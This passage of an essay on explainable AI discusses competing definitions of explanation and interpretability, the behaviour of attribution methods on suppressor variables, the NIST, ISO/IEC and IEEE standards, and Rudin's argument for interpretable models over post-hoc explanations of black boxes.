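Many popular methods give such an input a score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for what a range of methods return on a similar two-input problem, and most gave the suppressor some importance. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among the methods affected. A common check on an attribution is to remove the highlighted feature and see whether the model's accuracy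 falls. Here it would fall, so the check would support the score that misled the doctor. A simpler model wouldn't help either, since x₁ − x₂ is already about as simple as a model can be.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several things people can mean when they call a feature unimportant. These meanings give the following answers for x₂.

| Meaning of "important" | Is x₂ important? |
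|---|---|
| The model's output changes if x₂ changes and x₁ stays the same | Yes |
| The best achievable predictions get worse without x₂ | Yes |
| x₂ adds information about z for someone who already knows x₁ | Yes |
| x₂ on its own is statistically related to z | No |
| Changing x₂ in the real world would change z | No |

Some of these meanings coincide under certain assumptions. In a properly randomised experiment, for instance, a feature is statistically unrelated to the outcome exactly when changing it has no effect on that outcome. Raskutti and colleagues don't choose among the meanings because they see them as answers to different scientific questions. They conclude that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only if both target the same meaning. If they are right, many published comparisons between attribution methods may have no clear interpretation.

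### Haufe's programme

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to settle such questions before they design anything. They complain that the inventors of LIME never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues propose six steps instead. Researchers would find out what information people need, turn those needs into formal problems, and design methods to solve them. They would then analyse the methods mathematically, test them on data with known answers, and finally work on further qualities such as robustness.

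Haufe and colleagues give the statistical association property as an example of a formal requirement. An attribution method has this property if it gives significant non-zero scores only to features that are statistically related to the target. A method that highlights x₂ does not have it. They argue that attributions need this property if people are to use them to check models and data, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the real world.

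The requirement made new kinds of work possible. Wilming and colleagues generated artificial images in which they knew which pixels were related to the correct label, and found that most of the methods they tested couldn't distinguish those pixels from suppressors. Other researchers have added artificial lesions to brain scans so that they know which areas a correct explanation should highlight.

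Some attribution methods do meet the requirement under stated conditions. Pattern, for example, scores each input of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the disease example the output equals z. The covariance of x₂ with z is zero, because baseline and severity are independent, while the covariance of x₁ with z is the variance of z, which is positive. Pattern therefore highlights the marker and ignores the baseline. Later work extended it to non-linear models as PatternGAM and PatternLocal. In this case later results did build on earlier ones, but the method came before the definition. Pattern dates from 2014, and when Wilming and colleagues proposed the requirement in 2021, they wrote that feature importance still lacked a formal definition.

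Another example from Raskutti and colleagues shows that the requirement also has a weakness. Two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each coin alone is unrelated to the outcome, since knowing how it landed leaves the chances even, but together the coins determine the outcome. Under the statistical association property, a method must give both coins a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues mention that scientists hope explanations will reveal complex interactions between genes, but a method with this property would miss an interaction like the one between the coins. In real interactions, the individual features are often somewhat associated with the outcome, so cases like the coins may be rare in practice. The example still suggests that the property can't be necessary for every purpose Haufe and colleagues have in mind.

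### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn their argument into five things to look for in a paper about explaining AI:

1. A precise definition of what the paper is trying to achieve, tied to a use and to the people concerned. A method that extracts "human-understandable concepts" fails if its authors don't define a concept.
2. Claims that an experiment could refute.
3. Tests of whether the explanations are faithful to the model, chosen to suit the stated aim. A convincing picture is not a test.
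4. A concrete use in the real world. "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. An evaluation in the intended setting with people involved. Where that is impossible, authors can use an automatic measure that earlier work has validated for the same task.

The definition need not be mathematical, as long as readers can tell what the authors are explaining and to whom. The team found a formal definition in 11% of the papers it surveyed, but more may meet this standard.

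The team says that earlier research has met each requirement separately, though perhaps no single paper meets all five. Srinivas admits that the team's own papers don't always comply, and would not call a paper bad for missing some requirements. The second requirement is an exception, since authors should consider removing claims that aren't easily falsifiable. The team also wants reviewers to give credit for formulating a problem or designing an evaluation. Otherwise, a researcher who spends a year on a definition may lose out to one who publishes three methods.

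### Whether a definition would settle the disputes

Researchers have recently proposed many definitions of interpretability. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) called interpretability research "ill-posed" because existing definitions gave no guidance on how to build an interpretable model, and they proposed a new definition. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), by the same lead authors, sets four conditions for interpretability. A user must be able to predict the model's outputs, the model must keep only the information its task requires, its variables must have the same meaning in the model as they do to people, and the model must be of a kind the user can reason about.

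Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that the missing standard is the true causal model of the system being explained. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks researchers to specify the exact quantity they want to infer before they ask what a part of the network does. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field lacks a criterion for evaluation, and they propose judging insights by the decisions and interventions they make possible. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) includes both correctness and a measurable gain in understanding in its definition of an explanation.

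These authors agree that the field lacks a standard, but the standards they propose can conflict. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that ordinary feature attribution fails their second condition, while Létoffé and colleagues want to keep feature attribution and rebuild it on formal logic. They also differ over simple models such as x₁ − x₂. Anyone who can subtract can predict this model's outputs, so it does well on Barbiero's first condition, but Haufe and colleagues use models like it to show how easily people misread simple ones.

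A definition can also contain the conclusion it is used to prove. Karimi proves that access to the true causal model is enough to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions. But he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches that model, so much of the result follows from the definition. Someone who wanted a different kind of answer could accept the proof and still disagree that the causal model is enough.

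Even counterfactual explanations, which have a clear formula, shift the disagreement to how the distance d should be measured. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without reaching a consensus. If the bank counted a year of credit history as a smaller change, the same formula would produce advice to wait instead of earning more. Mathematics also cannot show that a definition captures what people wanted. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can readily validate a formalisation by formal means, and they recommend seeking agreement among people from different disciplines and professions.

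Freiesleben and König answer this objection by arguing that a definition need only fit a stated purpose, and they use age as an example. An applicant who wants to get the loan next time can't become younger, so a counterfactual meant to guide action should leave age unchanged. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the bank would have lent to a younger person, so a counterfactual meant for contesting the decision should be free to change age. Stating the purpose settles the disagreement about age, and it also settles the question about x₂. The engineer deciding which inputs to keep should count x₂ as important, but the doctor looking for signs of disease should not.

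This is a good reply when the purpose is narrow enough to test. Freiesleben and König would evaluate a debugging tool by studying whether it helps developers debug, and a tool that estimates a property of the data by running it on simulated data where they know the answer. The reply is less convincing for a purpose such as "understanding the model", which they call vague, because people can disagree about what understanding requires just as they disagree about explanation.

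The reply also limits what definitions can achieve. Srinivas hopes for something like ImageNet, a single challenge on which progress would count as progress for everyone, but the team's joint paper explicitly declines to recommend one universal benchmark. If every purpose needs its own definition, research on each purpose, such as guiding loan applicants or debugging, could build on earlier work on that purpose without the field ever agreeing on what an explanation is.

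## The view that explainability has no single definition

Some researchers think the field should do without a single definition of explanation. Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that one definition is neither feasible nor desirable while the field is still young. Their short workshop paper draws on the social construction of technology, a theory of how different groups give a technology its form and meaning.

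### Bicycles before brakes

Ehsan and Riedl use the bicycle as an example. The first bicycles had no brakes because the young men who rode them wanted the thrill of controlling something dangerous. Riders, their families and mechanics all had their own ideas of what a bicycle should be, which is called "interpretive flexibility" in the theory. Over time, some designs became standard and others disappeared, such as the penny-farthing of the 1800s, with its huge front wheel and small back one. This settling down is called "closure".

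Groups of researchers within explainable AI produce different kinds of explanations and test them differently. Those who work on language often explain a system's answer with extra text that justifies it. Those who work on images may use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture most closely related to the label. Ehsan and Riedl expect this variety because the field is young, whereas the bicycle has had 200 years to settle. They also warn against settling on a definition too early. Much of the first research treated developers and data scientists as the people who needed explanations, and interest in people without AI training grew later. Ehsan and Riedl argue that fixing a definition at the start would have left no room for much of that later work.

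This is plausible but hard to test, and an early definition need not have had that effect. DARPA's definition already put end users first when its programme began. The comparison with bicycles is also weak because a rider soon finds out whether a bicycle works and can buy a different one next time. Explanations rarely go through that kind of selection. Suh and colleagues found tests on people in fewer than 1% of papers, so a poor idea of explanation can survive for years beside a good one. Closure may also never come. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), which applies the same theory to generative AI, leaves open whether closure is possible there.

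### Different questions about the same refusal

One reason to accept several definitions of explainability comes from philosophy and would also apply to a mature field. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which asks why one thing happened instead of certain alternatives. The question also sets the standard for which answers are relevant, and the right answer can change when the alternatives change.

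Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and it refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and has a two-year credit history. The bank lends to a neighbour with the same income and a ten-year history, and to a colleague with a two-year history who earns £60,000. If the applicant asks why the neighbour got a loan and they didn't, the answer is credit history, but if they ask about the colleague, the answer is income, and both answers are true of the same model.

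The methods described earlier also use different points of comparison. SHAP compares the applicant's result with the model's average prediction, while a counterfactual explanation compares the applicant with a slightly different version of the same person who would have got the loan. If the two methods emphasise different features, this may be because they make different comparisons, and neither has to be wrong.

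Tim Miller brought this idea to a wide audience in AI with a 2019 review of social science research on explanation. The review reported that people prefer contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this and not that?". Sokol and Flach credit the review with reshaping the field. They also recount that Miller and colleagues had earlier complained that AI researchers were neglecting what explanations are for and who receives them, a situation Miller's team called "inmates running the asylum".

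Sokol and Flach make explanation depend on the person asking as well as the question. They summarise their definition in a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

Transparency here means the information that people can get out of the system, and the vertical bar means "given". Somebody, or a program acting for them, has to reason from that information using what the recipient already knows, and the result should be understanding. The formula can't be used to calculate anything, but it does separate seeing how a system works from understanding it. A small decision tree, which reaches its result through yes-or-no questions, is both transparent and explainable to someone who can read it. A tree with thousands of branches is still fully transparent, but hardly anyone can reason with it. A program can help by searching the large tree for a similar case with a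 different outcome.

Even a small decision tree can mislead people. Sokol and Flach cite Bell and colleagues (2022), who found that people without technical expertise assumed the feature at the top of a tree was the most important.

Even if the definition of explainability depends on the recipient, researchers can test what the recipient understands instead of relying on their opinion. Sokol and Flach suggest questioning people after an explanation, much as a teacher examines pupils. They distinguish understanding from recall, because someone who has memorised the answers may still fail on a related problem. A loan applicant who feels well informed but can't say what would change the bank's decision has not understood it.

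Pluralism can also clear up some disputes that look factual, such as whether neural networks are explainable. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026), written while DARPA's programme was still running, traces much of this disagreement to different expectations of what an explanation should do. If it only has to name the inputs that mattered, researchers can produce one for a neural network. It is much harder to show how the network used those inputs, or to guarantee that the explanation comes from the process that made the decision.

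Sheh and Monteath think the application should determine what is required of an explanation. When a service robot surprises its user, they think a plausible account that the user will accept may be better than the true one, but investigators of a self-driving car accident need the true account.

### Five definitions and one loan

Definitions of explainability vary widely. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms that researchers often use interchangeably, among them "intelligibility", "explicability" and "simulatability", and give examples of circular definitions such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". *Systematic Literature Review* (2025) collected 15 definitions of explainable AI from research on education alone. One defines it as a field of research, another as an ability of machines, and others as a set of methods. At least two require only that "human experts" understand the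 results, which would exclude most pupils.

Some of these differences are only in wording, but others change whether a particular system counts as interpretable. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that respect the constraints of their domain and provide their own explanations. "Explainable" machine learning adds a second model to account for a black box, and Rudin objects to calling this approximation an explanation.

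Afroogh and colleagues make a similar distinction in a glossary of definitions they call provisional. They define explainable AI as using a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance to explain a black box. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in their much-cited survey, instead define explainability relative to an audience. They call an AI system explainable to a given audience if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

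Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do, want a definition that developers can build to. *In Terms of Explainability* compares several such definitions. In the one with the most parts, by Köhl and colleagues, a system is explainable if some means can produce information that makes any representative of a target group understand a chosen aspect of the system in a given context. Chazette's definition requires only that the information contribute to understanding.

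*In Terms of Explainability* combines these definitions and adds a goal for the explanation. It also allows one system to explain another, even at a different time and in a different place. In its example, Bob fails to get a coffee from a smart machine and gives up, and an app later tells him that the machine was still being cleaned. The paper's final definition is stricter and requires "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding.

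To compare the definitions, suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan and LIME gives the applicant two reasons, low income and a short credit history. For similar applications, the outputs of LIME's simple model are close to the network's but don't match them exactly. The bank tests the reasons on a group of typical applicants. Most can use the reasons to predict what the network would do with similar applications, but a few can't.

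| Definition | Has the bank explained the refusal? |
|---|---|
| Rudin | No. LIME's reasons come from an approximation, and the network is not interpretable |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Yes, in the sense of "explainable AI", which they use for approximations like this |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Yes, for the applicants who find the network's functioning clear as a result |
| Köhl and colleagues | No. Some typical applicants still don't understand |
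| *In Terms of Explainability*, final version | No. The bank can measure a gain in understanding but can't prove that the reasons are correct |

These researchers could agree on every fact about the case and still give different answers, because they differ over whether an explanation has to be accurate, how many people have to understand it, and whether "explainability" describes a model or something a program adds to it.

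The classifications change if the bank uses a simple points model like the one by Chen and colleagues. Afroogh and colleagues would call this model interpretable and so would not count it as explainable AI, but under Barredo Arrieta's definition it would be explainable to anyone who could follow the points. Readers therefore learn little from a paper that describes a credit model as "explainable" unless they know whose definition it uses.

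A conclusion about explainable AI can also follow from the definition alone. Afroogh and colleagues reason that if an explanatory model completely matched the black-box model it explains, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explainable AI. By their definition, an explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This definition is consistent, but it isn't evidence that the methods perform badly.

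*In Terms of Explainability* has the opposite difficulty. It grants that correctness isn't strictly necessary for something to be an explanation, but includes it in the definition because explanations based on false information are undesirable. Under that definition, a wrong explanation is not an explanation, so a researcher who wanted to count how often explanations are wrong would need another word for the wrong ones.

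### What standards bodies have written

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids this problem by separating the meaning of "explanation" from its quality. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's approach. They deliberately define an explanation broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Their four principles apply to systems that somebody intends or requires to be explainable:

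- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

The bank's two reasons meet the first principle and do fairly well on the second. Whether they meet the third depends on how closely LIME's model follows the network. For the fourth, the bank would have to check whether the network can detect when an applicant is unlike any in its training data.

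Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that making an explanation more meaningful to its audience can make it less accurate. A neuroscience professor, for example, would describe the same finding in detail to a colleague and much more simply to friends. The principles don't specify how much accuracy the professor may give up for the friends, but they let researchers report the loss separately.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a joint technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use "explainability" as an umbrella term, without separating it from "interpretability". They define it as the property that lets a particular audience understand "the reasons for the system's behaviour".

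ISO/IEC uses "reasons" unusually broadly, to cover both rationales, which identify what affected the system's decision, and justifications, which only have to be sufficient for choosing that decision. Suppose the network rejected the applicant because of a pattern linked to their postcode, but their income was also low enough to warrant a refusal. A program that reports only the low income gives a justification, which counts as an explanation under ISO/IEC's definition. Under NIST's principles it also counts as an explanation, but an inaccurate one. Freiesleben and König would object more strongly, because they distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from good reasons for it and want explanations to give the actual ones.

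ISO/IEC defend their broad definition by arguing that an end user may get more from an explanation that concentrates on things they can understand and control, even if it is less faithful to the system's inner workings. That makes sense for an applicant who wants to succeed next time, but it would badly mislead one who suspected discrimination, because the answer about income would hide the role of the postcode. ISO/IEC also list ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons among the aims of explainability, and a justification of this kind can't do that.

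The engineering association IEEE (2022) published its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, 7001-2021, in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which treats explainability as the part of transparency that concerns how far a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". ISO/IEC, by contrast, keep transparency outside their concept of explainability. Winfield and colleagues present their definition as workable and doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted one.

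The draft deals with variety by setting separate requirements for five groups: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and every level above 0 is a property that an assessor can find present or absent. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a care robot. Its user might ask "why did you do that?" and get a simple answer, or, at a higher level, ask what the robot would do if the user fell down. An accident investigator would want a record of events and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. The published standard kept the principle of measurable levels, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

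Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 defines explainability as the ability to give an understandable rationale that suits the context, including the key factors behind a decision. In its example, a fraud-detection tool shows investigators the features that contributed most to an alert, and gives merchants a plain-language reason and the steps they can take. The index defines transparency separately but counts publications on the two together. According to the index, nobody has the standardised data needed to track explainability over time.

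Researchers show little sign of having adopted any of these definitions. *In Terms of Explainability* cites the IEEE standard as evidence that the field needs standards, but builds its own definition from four research papers. Afroogh and colleagues wrote their own glossary, and in July 2026 Moshkovitz and colleagues still found no consensus on what an explanation is. These are only a few papers, and the ISO/IEC specification is recent, so more researchers may still adopt these definitions.

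Organisations seem more responsive to standards in general. In survey results in the AI Index 2026, 36% of respondents said ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, influenced their responsible AI practices, and 33% said the same of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both documents cover more than explainability, and the figures don't show that anyone uses a particular definition of it.

### Whether a claim can still fail

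The main objection to pluralism is that if every meaning is acceptable, no claim to have explained a system can be wrong. Afroogh and colleagues complain that vague concepts let some defenders of explainable AI remain "strategically flexible" when criticized. For example, a company might advertise its credit model as explainable. If applicants don't understand the explanations, the company can reply that it wrote them for engineers, and if engineers find them inaccurate, it can reply that they were only meant to give applicants a general idea. Researchers who call for formal definitions share this worry.

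Ehsan and Riedl anticipate the objection and say that pluralism doesn't mean "anything goes". They want authors to state precisely what they mean by explainability and justify how it serves the field's shared goals. But the main goal they name is making an AI system's functioning or decisions easy for people to understand. On its own, this requirement excludes very little, since even the answer that hid the role of the postcode was easy to understand.

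A better reply is to set a standard for each context of use before testing anything. The bank could promise that at least 80% of refused applicants will be able to tell which of two changes would get them the loan, and that the network will approve the application once they make that change. The promise would fail if too many applicants chose wrongly or if the network still refused them after the change. The bank couldn't then excuse itself by showing that the same explanation helps its engineers, because they would have a separate standard. The IEEE draft shows that a standards body can write such requirements for several audiences.

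A single definition could still have a place in such a system. In *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Herrera recommends the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which Herrera helped write, as a "solid convergence point" because it includes both audience and understanding. Researchers could all use that definition and specify a different audience each time. But it doesn't specify whether the details or reasons have to be true, so two teams could accept it and still disagree about the postcode.

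Someone also has to decide which contexts count, and the people concerned don't have equal influence. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* recalls a criticism that early research on the social construction of technology treated all groups as equals, and so obscured the power some of them had to settle a technology's meaning. A bank can choose to explain its model to its own loan officers and then show that it has met their needs. ISO/IEC list ten kinds of stakeholder, including the "AI subject", but the list doesn't help an applicant who was refused a loan if the bank can choose whichever kind is easiest to satisfy. Standards for each context answer the objection only if a regulator, or someone else independent of the bank, decides which ones the bank must meet.

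## The view that explaining black-box models is the wrong aim

A regulator could also ask whether the bank needs a black box at all. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for asking this in a May 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Rudin urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, credit or medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes. On this view, researchers can't agree on what makes a good post-hoc explanation because none can do what the field has promised.

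Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the black box was worth using.

### A risk score in the courts

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The company keeps the formula secret. The score uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see the formula will struggle to show that an error mattered.

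Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list that the program CORELS learned from data. The rule list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two were similarly accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, and anyone can check the rule list's predictions against a person's date of birth and criminal record.

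COMPAS also shows how a post-hoc explanation can go wrong. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS scores. Because that model depended on race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. An approximation can therefore reproduce a model's outputs without correctly explaining them. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions".

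### The case against explaining to win trust

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers, took the argument further. Their argument applies only to post-hoc explanations of complex models, and only when the aim is to help end users trust a system appropriately and contest its mistakes. They accept that the same methods can help developers find faults.

They begin with four symptoms. Explanations often fail to give people the right amount of trust, and developers benefit from them more than end users do. Explanations can also backfire, for example by overloading people with detail. The people who most need help, such as those with little education or experience of computers, get the least. Most of the evidence comes from user studies.

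Afroogh and colleagues then look for causes. They describe a paradox in which explanations detailed enough to be accurate are too complicated for most users, and simpler ones are inaccurate. They also describe users confusing levels of explanation, by reading a program's report about an algorithm as a person's reasons, and confusing correlation with causation. For example, if LIME highlights age in a loan decision, an applicant may conclude that age affects whether people repay, although the score describes only the model.

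They attribute five false assumptions to the field:

- People need to understand an algorithm, or at least benefit from understanding it, before they trust it.
- AI systems reason in much the way people do.
- Both people and AI systems form knowledge largely by computing from data.
- AI systems can form reliable knowledge without continuing feedback from experts.
- Explanations lead users to trust a system as much as it deserves.

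The first and last matter most here. If explanations make people trust wrong outputs as readily as right ones, using them to win trust is dangerous. The third and fourth seem less important, because a programmer can write a useful counterfactual explanation without believing either.

Researchers can accept much of this criticism without giving up on explanation. In *XAI is in trouble*, Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024) list four problems: researchers disagree about the field's scope, lack precise, shared definitions, give doubtful motivations for their work, and evaluate it inconsistently. They suspect that AI researchers have handled ideas from other disciplines badly or have not been rigorous enough, and they recommend improvements. Co-author Marques-Silva complains that the most popular methods offer no guarantees of rigour, but he also works with Létoffé on rebuilding feature attribution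 with formal logic.

Afroogh and colleagues think such reforms would leave the field's flawed foundations in place. To show that the foundations are flawed, they need an argument that would still hold if researchers did everything well.

### The argument from incomplete faithfulness

Rudin supplied most of that argument, and Afroogh and colleagues build on it. It has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
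2. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.
3. So every simple explanation of a black box is unfaithful somewhere.
4. The user can't tell where, and so can't trust any particular explanation.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong for one person in ten, and people cannot tell whether the explanation they received is wrong.

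**Step 1** depends on what "matched" means. Suppose a bank's network contains a million numbers but refuses exactly those applicants who earn less than £45,000. That rule matches the network's output for every applicant, although the network's calculation is very different. The bank could then throw the network away. Afroogh and colleagues call this "self-elimination" and treat it as a contradiction in the field's approach. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), about a talk by von Luxburg, has a similar dilemma as its title. But this would be a good outcome for the bank, which learned the rule only because somebody analysed the network. The step also depends on an explanation being a second model. This is true of LIME, but a counterfactual explanation is only a claim about two versions of one application.

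Rao (2025) proves **Step 2** in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If an explanation had a shorter program and agreed with the model on every input, that program would also compute the model, which contradicts the definition of the model's shortest program. An explanation with a shorter program must therefore differ from the model on at least one input.

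The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest possible program, which may be far smaller than the network the bank runs, so the one-sentence rule above is consistent with the theorem. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so the bank may not know how far it can simplify before errors appear. The theorem doesn't imply that the errors are common or important, since an error on one strange application would satisfy it. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler and still accurate if it only has to hold for a limited range of inputs.

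Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the reasoning to systems that generate text and images. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

average log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output

Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the correct output, so a good system has low perplexity. The right-hand side is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output. If the system is good and correct outputs are complex, a completely faithful explanation has to be long, and people can't read or remember very long explanations.

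This result is weaker for text than for images. A program can always just print the output, so the right-hand side of the inequality is never much larger than the output itself. For a chatbot that writes one-page answers, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than a page, whereas an image can contain millions of numbers. Unlike Rudin, Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

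**Step 3** treats leaving something out as a kind of unfaithfulness. Suppose the network refused an applicant because of a low income and a particular postcode. The explanation "your income counted against you" would be incomplete but true, while "your income was the only reason" would be false. Afroogh and colleagues define completeness and faithfulness separately in their glossary, but their "proxy model paradox" groups together explanations that lack either one. They argue that any such explanation needs a third model to explain how it relates to the original, and that if that model is also imperfect, it needs a fourth, and so on without end. But the bank can find out how far to rely on its explanation without a third model, by running the network and the explanation on 10,000 applications and counting the disagreements.

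Philosophers of science have long discussed when a simplified account is good enough. Scientists often use idealisations, deliberate distortions such as treating a surface as frictionless. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) accepts that scientists may never remove all of them, but asks for a justification before anyone uses them to draw conclusions about the real world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful description of a reliable model can give some understanding of a subject even without a full explanation, because the description identifies the features the model uses and how they are connected. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) is stricter and points out that in a scientific explanation, both what explains and what is explained have to be true.

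An incomplete explanation can meet that standard if each of its claims is true and the reader knows that something is missing, but it may still be useless. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Even if both maps correctly show which parts of the photograph the network relied on, they don't explain why it produced one label rather than the other.

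Step 4 is strongest when the user has no access to the model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare explanations with Newtonian physics, which engineers can use safely because they know when it breaks down. An applicant who receives two reasons from LIME doesn't know when those reasons are unreliable. Swamy, Frej and Käser write in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* that work in areas such as healthcare and education tends to rely on a single explanation method, so users may never see a conflicting answer that would make them doubt the first.

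*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023), an account by practitioners, describes users who preferred to use the explanation in place of the model rather than as an approximation of it. The explanation was much less accurate than the model, but it was simpler and tended to confirm what they already believed.

An engineer or regulator with access to the model can check "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" by entering £45,000 and seeing whether the model approves the loan. Checking that the network used income, and not something correlated with it, is harder, and researchers disagree about how to do it. The four steps therefore give good reason to distrust a simple account of everything a model does, but not to distrust every answer to a narrow question about it.

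Rudin also objects that a true counterfactual explanation may not help a loan applicant, because the easiest change differs between applicants. One person could reduce their debt by $5,000 and save more, while another would find it easier to get a job that paid $500 more a week. The bank doesn't know which change is easier for a particular applicant, and the applicant may only find out by trying.

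### How accurate the alternatives are

Replacing black boxes is attractive only if the replacements predict well. Rudin argues that they usually do on structured data (tables in which each column has a clear meaning). In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed data problems that it could then correct.

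Rudin explains such results with the "Rashomon set", the collection of all models that predict a given dataset about equally well. When the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect good interpretable models in many fields, but admits that finding them can take a lot of computation and expert time.

Later studies mostly support Rudin on tabular data, with exceptions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but only by a limited amount. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. However, that study also found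 that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable, which fits less well with Rudin's view.

*XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features interpretable. The paper compares this network with three black-box models and two interpretable ones, logistic regression and decision trees. The scores below are macro F1, which averages performance over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. The first two score columns show the results for the best model of each kind.

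| Dataset | Black box | Logistic regression or decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

The familiar models come within 0.02 of the best black box on two datasets but are 0.19 behind on GE. XNNTab comes within 0.02 on six of the seven datasets. However, its inventors ran the comparison, and Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they compare them with. A person may also find a network with interpretable features harder to follow than a short decision tree.

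The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends partly on how the features combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) discusses generalised additive models, which give each feature its own score and add the scores. They compete well with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but do worse when the outcome depends on many features acting together. For example, a debt might be risky only for someone with a low income, no savings and an unstable job, which separate scores can't express. Gradient-boosted trees, rather than deep networks, are generally the most accurate models for tables. They combine many decision trees and are harder to interpret than a single tree.

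A bank can't easily predict which interpretable model will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) usually did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead at predicting categories, such as "repay" or "default", and standard measures of a dataset's complexity didn't help to choose a method, so the bank would have to try several.

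There is less evidence for images. Rudin describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, which may be harder to understand.

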